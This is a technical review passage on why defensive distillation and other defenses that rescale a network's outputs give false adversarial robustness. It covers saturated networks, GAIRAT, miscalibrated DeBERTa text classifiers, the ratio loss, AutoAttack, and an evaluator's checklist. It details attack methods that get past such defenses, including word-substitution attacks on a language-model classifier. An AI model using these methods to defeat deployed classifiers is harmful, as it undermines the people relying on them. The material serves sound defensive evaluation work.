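Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, tested networks that classified news articles by topic and movie reviews as good or bad. Their attack goes through the words in order of gradient, largest first. It deletes a word, inserts one next to it, or replaces it with a synonym, a common typo or a word found in only one class.

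They distilled at temperatures from 10 to 40, adding a small loss term on the hard labels that the 2015 procedure doesn't have. The attack succeeded 96.1% to 98.1% of the time on the distilled networks, compared with 98.2% and 98.4% on the undistilled ones. It needed slightly more changes on the distilled networks, where the average for news articles rose from 3.5 to between 3.9 and 4.5. Distillation gave little protection, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered movie reviews from 88.5% to between 78.0% and 82.5%.

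The attack was not designed to defeat distillation, but Soll and colleagues suggested that gradient masking hardly affects it because it uses the gradient only to rank words. If the ranking is poor, the attack is less efficient but can still move on to the next word. Examples made on an undistilled network also transferred to the distilled networks nearly as often as to a retrained undistilled one (about 33% versus 37% for news articles).

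Kuzlu, Catak and colleagues (2022) reported in *The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction Models* that distillation worked for neural networks that predict how a base station in a wireless network should aim its signal. These networks output a set of continuous numbers, not a class, although the paper describes distillation with the usual softmax formula. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method and three iterative variants, including PGD.

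None of these attacks was adapted to the defense, even though Kuzlu and colleagues wrote that distillation lowers gradients to zero and makes the standard loss impractical for an attacker. The table gives the mean squared prediction error under PGD in one of their indoor scenarios:

| Maximum change ε | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.0011 | 0.0003 | 0.0026 |
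| 0.05 | 0.0027 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 |
| 0.08 | 0.0051 | 0.0024 | 0.0026 |
| 0.10 | 0.0068 | 0.0033 | 0.0026 |

Kuzlu and colleagues concluded that distillation is more resilient to stronger attacks. But the distilled network's error hardly changes as ε more than triples, and its error under the weakest attack is more than twice the undefended network's. Vanishing gradients or a network whose predictions barely depend on its input could produce this pattern. An attack using gradients from an undefended substitute would have helped distinguish these explanations from real robustness.

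*Defensive Distillation based Adversarial Attacks Mitigation Method for Channel Estimation* (2022) tests a similar defense on networks that estimate how a radio signal changes on its way to the receiver. The distilled network is typically smaller than the one that teaches it, as in ordinary distillation. The paper lists a "Carlini & Wagner" attack among its methods, but describes it as based on a zero-sum game and gives a squared-error objective instead of the logit difference used in the 2016 attack. The defense may therefore not have been tested against the 2016 attack.

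### Protection and test case

Surveys have continued to recommend or list the defense. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) names it and adversarial training as the most effective defenses. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) describes it as successful on images. Other papers report its weaknesses, such as *Design of secure and robust cognitive system for malware detection* (2022), which lists three ways around it: choosing a better loss, taking gradients before the softmax, and transferring examples from an easier network.

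Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, listed distillation among current defenses for systems that learn by trial and error from rewards, but being listed isn't evidence that it protects them. For classifiers of radio signals, *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) instead calls adversarial training the well-validated and widely used approach, but notes that it generalizes poorly to attacks not used in training.

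Distilled networks also serve as targets for testing new attacks and optimizers. Rando, Molinari and colleagues (2025) trained an MNIST classifier with the full 2015 procedure at T = 100 for *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences*. They were studying optimizers that estimate a gradient by evaluating a function at nearby points, and wanted to know whether the directions to those points should be perpendicular to each other or chosen independently at random.

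Their attack minimizes a difference of log-probabilities plus a penalty on distance. At T = 1, this difference equals the logit difference, so saturation doesn't flatten it as long as the logarithms are accurate. On 100 images, with 30,000 function evaluations per image, most methods with perpendicular directions did better once the number of directions reached about a third of the number of pixels.

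This experiment compares optimizers on the same distilled network, so it doesn't depend on whether distillation protects the network. It can't measure that protection, because Rando and colleagues didn't attack an undistilled network. They counted an image as solved when an optimizer came close enough to the lowest loss any method found, not when the classifier changed its label.

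## Evaluating defenses that change the scale of the outputs, 2017 to 2026

Several later defenses changed the size of a network's logits, sometimes accidentally, without using distillation. Standard attacks then failed for reasons unrelated to robustness, as other researchers showed by rescaling the outputs before attacking.

### A network of saturated units, 2017

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, took their idea from biological neurons, parts of which respond like switches, so most small changes in their input have no effect. To train artificial networks that behave similarly, they added a penalty to the loss that pushes each unit toward a flat part of its response curve. For sigmoid units, which output σ(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−h)) for an input h, the penalty was the slope, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)). For ReLU units, which output max(h,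 0), the penalty was the output itself. They applied the penalty to every layer, including the logits, and gradually increased its weight during training.

The table shows accuracy on MNIST under the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25:

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, fully connected | 0% | 81.71% | 94.43% |
| ReLU, fully connected | 0.41% | 91.04% | 94.59% |
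| Convolutional | 5.62% | 83.83% | 98.45% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than 3 percentage points. The saturated networks also resisted targeted attacks that took many steps. In the most extreme case, an attack using the Adam optimizer ran for 30 million steps without producing the target label. L-BFGS usually fooled the ordinary network in one or two iterations, but most attempts against the saturated network failed even after 1,000 iterations.

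These failures go beyond those on distilled networks, where a targeted cross-entropy computed from the logits still has a large gradient. Here the hidden units are saturated too. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the slope of every sigmoid layer, which is about exp(−|h|) for large inputs. At h = 50 the slope is about 2 × 10⁻²². Two such layers give a factor of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, close to the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, so even the derivatives of the logits can vanish.

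In April 2017, Brendel and Bethge trained their own fully connected networks with the penalty in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, compared with none in the ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so the fast gradient sign method returned those images unchanged.

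To get usable gradients, the attack used a copy of the sigmoid network with a lower gain, the factor that multiplies the sigmoid's input. It computed the gradient on the copy, and the resulting images were tested on the original network. In the ReLU network the softmax was saturated, so the attack scaled down the final layer's outputs instead.

| Saturated network | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, ordinary attack | Accuracy, attack with stable gradients |
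|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

The ReLU result is the closer parallel to distillation, because changing the scale of the outputs was enough to defeat the defense. In the comment's own test on the sigmoid network, the attack was highly successful only at gains below 0.001, which is a larger reduction than the modest one the comment describes.

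Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original networks or code, so they couldn't be sure the same attack would defeat those networks. They concluded that the reported robustness might come entirely from numerical failure, and that Nayebi and Ganguli had yet to rule this out.

### Dividing the logits, 2020

In 2019, Atzmon and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a method based on neural level sets. PGD barely worked on it until Croce and Hein divided its logits by a constant. At each scale, they ran PGD for 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss for 1,000 test images, changing each pixel by at most 0.031.

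Results for the full test set show how large the original error was. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% under AutoAttack.

An evaluator could also have noticed the problem without any rescaling. Croce and Hein ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss with three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and with an adaptive version that chooses its own step sizes. All seven attacks left accuracy at exactly 78.94%, whereas results on most other networks differed at least slightly. This agreement makes sense if the gradient is zero, because PGD then has no direction to step in and the step size has no effect. The few successes probably came from the random starting points.

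Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17% accuracy under attack, so the standard attack didn't mislead them, but it would have misled anyone who retested their network with the usual loss.

### Multiplying the logits, 2021

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, or GAIRAT, had the opposite problem. It is a form of adversarial training that concentrates on images near a decision boundary. For each training image, it counts the number of PGD steps κ, out of a maximum K, that the attack needs to change the label. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, give the weight of the image's loss as

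w = ½ · (1 + tanh(a + 5(1 − 2κ/K)))

where a is an adjustable constant. With a = 0 and K = 10, an image that the attack fools immediately has a weight of almost 1. An image that needs five steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that needs all ten has about 0.00005. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, attacked a GAIRAT network on CIFAR-10 after multiplying its logits by factors from 0.01 to 100. They did the same with two other adversarially trained networks. The table shows accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, with the originally reported figures on the left:

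| Training method | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

(Friendly adversarial training uses milder adversarial examples.)

Multiplying the logits by 10 made the attack stronger against GAIRAT but weaker against the other two networks, whose accuracy was lowest with their original logits. Ranking the networks by their lowest accuracy moved GAIRAT from first place to last. Increasing the number of PGD steps to 200 had not revealed the problem.

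Hitaj and colleagues wrote that multiplying the logits restored the gradients, and cited Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment as support. But that experiment divided the logits. Multiplying them makes the softmax more saturated and can't recover gradients that have rounded to zero. A better explanation is that small logits point the gradient in a poor direction.

Suppose an image of a cat has the logits 5, 0 and −2 for "cat", "dog" and "truck". Brightening one pixel raises the "dog" logit at a rate of 10, lowers the "truck" logit at a rate of 12, and leaves the "cat" logit unchanged. If these rates stay constant, the attacker should brighten the pixel, because "dog" wins after brightening it by just over 0.5, while "truck" wins only after darkening it by just over 0.58.

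The derivative of the untargeted cross-entropy has the same sign as 10·q(dog) − 12·q(truck). With the original logits, q(dog) is 0.0067 and q(truck) is 0.0009, so the derivative is positive and the attack brightens the pixel. If all the logits are 100 times smaller, the probabilities are 0.330 and 0.323, so the derivative is negative and the attack darkens the pixel. The softmax now gives both wrong classes almost equal weight, so the more distant class can determine the direction even though no number has rounded to zero. Multiplying these smaller logits by 100 restores the original direction. With the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10, distant classes can have even more influence.

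Kanai and colleagues found evidence that fits this explanation. On the training images, the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit clustered near zero for GAIRAT and three related methods. Ordinary adversarial training produced one group of images with gaps near zero and a second group with large gaps.

They blamed the small gaps themselves for making the networks vulnerable. But the size of a gap depends on the scale of the logits. Their own mathematical guarantee accounts for this by comparing the gap with the fastest rate at which the logits can change. Their comparison of attacks is stronger evidence. Nearly all of these methods did better than ordinary adversarial training under PGD, but worse under the strongest attack in AutoAttack.

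### Both errors in text classifiers, 2024

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced false robustness deliberately, in both directions. They trained DeBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Then they changed only the softmax temperature, which made the same model extremely overconfident or underconfident. The table shows accuracy under three attacks that replace words or letters:

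| Version of the model | Average confidence | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Overconfident | 99.98% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Underconfident | 50.00007% | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |

All three versions give every review the same label, so the differences come entirely from the attacks' search procedures.

There is only one wrong class here, so the underconfident version can't have the directional problem described above. Rounding is a more likely cause. Just above one half, consecutive 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If the model used this format, its average confidence was only about 12 steps above a tie. An attack that ranks words by their effect on the probability would then have had very little change to measure.

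Overconfidence can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues adapted Danskin Descent Direction, an adversarial training method for image classifiers, and its accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack was 66.73%. They traced its extreme confidence to a step that normalizes gradients during training. Adding that step to ordinary training had a similar effect.

Calibration corrected the temperature to the value that gave the lowest cross-entropy on a set of labeled reviews. Adversarial examples were generated against a copy of the model at this temperature and then tested on the original. With this correction, accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack fell from 65.60% to 21.64% on the overconfident version and from 66.73% to 22.89% on the Danskin model.

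Calibration hardly helped the attack on the underconfident model, lowering accuracy only from 32.18% to 31.52%. Searching directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best lowered it to 21.98%. Raina and colleagues suggest that calibration had trouble because the right temperature had to lie between 0 and 1. Judging by the model's average confidence, its logits had shrunk by a factor of about a million, so the right temperature was about one millionth. Ordinary gradient steps can easily overshoot such a small number. Searching over the logarithm of the temperature would make very small values as easy to reach as very large ones.

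The paper also proposes training at a high temperature, without distillation, as a defense. Accuracy after calibration rose from 21.11% at T = 1 to 35.18% at T = 200 under DeepWordBug, and from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one percentage point.

Raina and colleagues consider this improvement genuine, and it may be, because calibration had removed most of the false robustness from the other overconfident models. But the comparison doesn't include their stronger direct search for a temperature, and results varied by more than four points between training runs. Their explanation that larger differences between the logits make the label harder to change is also doubtful, because a larger difference doesn't mean that the text has to change more.

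### A claim about temperature in 2025

Xuan and colleagues made a stronger claim for image classifiers, based partly on how well their CIFAR-10 networks resisted untargeted PGD. They also tested an attack labeled "C&W", with the same limit on pixel changes:

| Training temperature | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under "C&W" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 27.79% |
| 1 | 0% | 19.19% |
| 30 | 91.09% | 43.35% |
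| 100 | 94.29% | 37.32% |

The apparent benefit of a high temperature against a different kind of attack, in the right-hand column, can't establish that the networks trained at higher temperatures are more robust, because that attack was weak. At T = 1, PGD fooled the network on every image, so an adversarial example existed within the limit each time, but "C&W" missed nearly a fifth of them. The paper also describes both attacks as using the standard cross-entropy, whereas Carlini and Wagner's loss uses the logits directly.

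Xuan and colleagues left two of AutoAttack's components out of their evaluation. They classed these components as targeted attacks, which their networks don't resist, because each pushes the input toward a particular wrong class. The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks helps explain why PGD fails, but it doesn't make the networks safer.

Xuan and colleagues also combined a high temperature with adversarial training, applying the temperature only to the loss on unaltered images. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% at T = 1 to 49.16% at T = 70, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. They called the experiment preliminary, and it included no attack on rescaled logits. GAIRAT had a similar advantage of about seven points over ordinary adversarial training until Hitaj and colleagues rescaled its logits.

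### The ratio loss and AutoAttack

To avoid the problem of scale, Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here y is the correct class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. The attacker tries to raise the loss, which lies between −1 and 0 when the network is right and is positive when it is wrong. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit has no effect either.

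For the cat image with logits 5, 0 and −2, the losses behave as follows:

| Quantity | Logits × 0.01 | Logits × 1 | Logits × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy derivative for the correct logit | −0.65 | −0.0076 | −7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ (effectively 0) |
| Logit difference, max zᵢ − z_y | −0.05 | −5 | −500 |
| Ratio loss | −5/7 | −5/7 | −5/7 |

The derivative in the left column is large, but its direction can still be wrong, as in the pixel example, so the attack may not work well at that scale.

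The logit difference is not scale-invariant, because its value and gradient grow with the logits. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme change of scale could, in principle, hide its gradient too. For PGD with an L∞ limit, the change would have to be enormous, because the attack uses only the gradient's sign, which stays the same until the numbers become too small or too large for the computer to represent.

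Across 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, Croce and Hein found that attacks using the logit difference left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using the ratio loss, and never more than 5 points lower. Average accuracy under their adaptive form of PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit difference and 48.53% with the ratio loss.

The ratio loss needs at least three classes. With two, the only possible denominator is the difference between the two logits, and the loss equals −1 for every correctly classified image. It therefore can't test a malware detector that only distinguishes malicious from benign files. The targeted version, for a target class t, needs four classes:

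targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The average in the denominator prevents a similar problem. If the target were the third-ranked class and the denominator were still z_π1 − z_π3, the loss would again be −1 until the ranking changed.

AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- adaptive PGD on the untargeted cross-entropy
- adaptive PGD on the targeted ratio loss, for nine wrong classes
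- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes
- Square Attack, which uses random search and up to 5,000 queries instead of gradients

The first three of AutoAttack's four attacks run for 100 steps. Adaptive PGD starts with a step size of twice the allowed distortion. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail.

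AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the originally reported figure for all but one of 49 defended networks without random components, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. One of these networks kept 89.48% accuracy under the attack with the cross-entropy loss but had 0% under the attack with the ratio loss, although such a gap can have causes other than scale.

### Rescaling the logits for each image

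The ratio loss ignores most of the logits. A loss that Yu and Xu proposed in 2023 uses all of them by keeping the cross-entropy and changing only its scale:

loss = cross-entropy of softmax(t·z/Δ), with t = 1

Here Δ is the gap between the two largest logits. The program treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. For the cat image, Δ is 5 and the rescaled logits are 1, 0 and −0.4. Multiplying the original logits by 0.01 or 100 changes Δ by the same factor, so the rescaled logits don't change, and the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's rescaled logit stays at −0.38.

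This also solves a problem with using a single divisor for the whole network. Dividing by 100 reduces a gap of 500 to a convenient 5, but it reduces a gap of 20 on another image to 0.2, at which point the gradient may give distant classes too much weight.

In July 2025, Yu and colleagues worked out which value of t minimizes the effect of rounding. In an untargeted attack that hasn't yet succeeded, the part of the gradient that matters most is

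c · (1 − q₁) · ∇(z_π2 − z_π1), where c = t/Δ

and q₁ is the top class's probability after rescaling. They assume that rounding adds an error of at most about 2⁻²³ in 32-bit arithmetic. This suits the subtraction 1 − q₁ when q₁ is close to 1, though most rounding errors are proportional to the numbers involved. Under this assumption, the relative error is smallest where c·(1 − q₁) is largest. If t is very small, so is c. If t is very large, 1 − q₁ vanishes. The best value satisfies

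t* = Δ · B(B − 1)/(−S)

B = Σⱼ exp(c(zⱼ − z_π1))

S = Σⱼ (zⱼ − z_π1) · exp(c(zⱼ − z_π1))

Because B and S depend on c, and therefore on t, a program has to solve this equation numerically. For the cat image, the solution is about 1.26. At t = 1, the older choice, c·(1 − q₁) is only about 3% below its maximum, so that choice was already nearly optimal for this image. The new loss, T-MIFPE, recalculates t* before each step and has separate versions for targeted attacks and for images that are already misclassified.

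Yu and colleagues compared the losses in 100 steps of PGD. These are the accuracies that remained on four defended CIFAR-10 networks, including the level-set network that Croce and Hein had rescaled:

| Defense | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | Ratio loss | Rescaled, t = 1 | Rescaled, t = t* | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
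| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

On the first three networks, 100 steps with a rescaled loss brought accuracy within half a percentage point of the AutoAttack result, which takes at least 4,900 steps. The theoretical choice of t added very little, as the cat example suggests. With MMA training, however, every loss left accuracy at least seven points above the AutoAttack result, so correcting the scale doesn't make a single attack sufficient.

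Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of ordinary cross-entropy to rounding. This explanation is convincing for the level-set network, where nearly all the gradients were zero. It is less certain for the two-point improvements on TRADES and fast adversarial training, because rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class has in the gradient, which would matter even in exact arithmetic. Repeating the cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two effects.

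### Checks for an evaluator

Carlini, Papernot and Brendel, who had worked on both sides of the distillation dispute, helped write *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses. The guide argues that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, and that evaluators should ask why those attacks might fail on a particular defense and adapt them accordingly. It includes a checklist that is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation, and warns against following it mechanically. Evaluators can quickly run several tests on a defense that may have changed the scale of the outputs.

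A good first test is to multiply the logits of an ordinary, undefended network by 100 and, separately, by 0.01, repeating the attack each time. If the attack's success rate falls, the attack can't be trusted on a defense that changes the scale of the outputs. Raina and colleagues built a similar control, an overconfident text classifier, which exposed the weakness of DeepWordBug. Carlini and colleagues similarly recommend testing new attacks on deliberately broken models.

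Next, the evaluator should count the gradient entries that are exactly zero and the images whose gradients are entirely zero. Comparing the logit gaps with those of an undefended network also helps to show whether the scale has changed. The gradients may not be useful even if few entries are zero, because small logits can misdirect an attack without producing any zeros.

The main attack should compute its loss from the logits, using the logit difference, the ratio loss or a cross-entropy rescaled for each image. If the hidden units are saturated, the evaluator also needs to reduce their gain, as Brendel and Bethge did.

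Evaluators should also repeat the standard cross-entropy attack with the outputs scaled up and down by several factors. Factors from 0.01 to 100 were enough to expose GAIRAT's weakness, but the underconfident text classifier needed a factor of about a million. Different scales may work best for different images, so an image should count as robust only if the attack fails at every scale. The evaluator then confirms each success on the original network. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining different attacks image by image in the same way, since comparing only their average success rates can overstate robustness.

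Repeating an attack at higher precision can show whether rounding was hindering it. The smaller of two probabilities rounds to zero at a logit gap of about 104 in 32-bit arithmetic, about 745 in 64-bit, and only about 17 in 16-bit, which some training methods use to save time. If the attack succeeds much more often at higher precision, rounding caused some of the apparent robustness. Higher precision doesn't fix the directional problem caused by small logits, so this test can't replace the attacks at different scales.

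Carlini and colleagues list further checks for detecting a faulty evaluation. Many small steps should work better than one large step, and a larger distortion limit should never make an attack less successful. With a very large limit, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. Attacks that use no gradients, or examples transferred from a similar network, should generally do worse than attacks with full access to the weights. Croce and Hein found the reverse on the level-set network. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 47.99%, while the gradient attack on cross-entropy left it at 79.67%.
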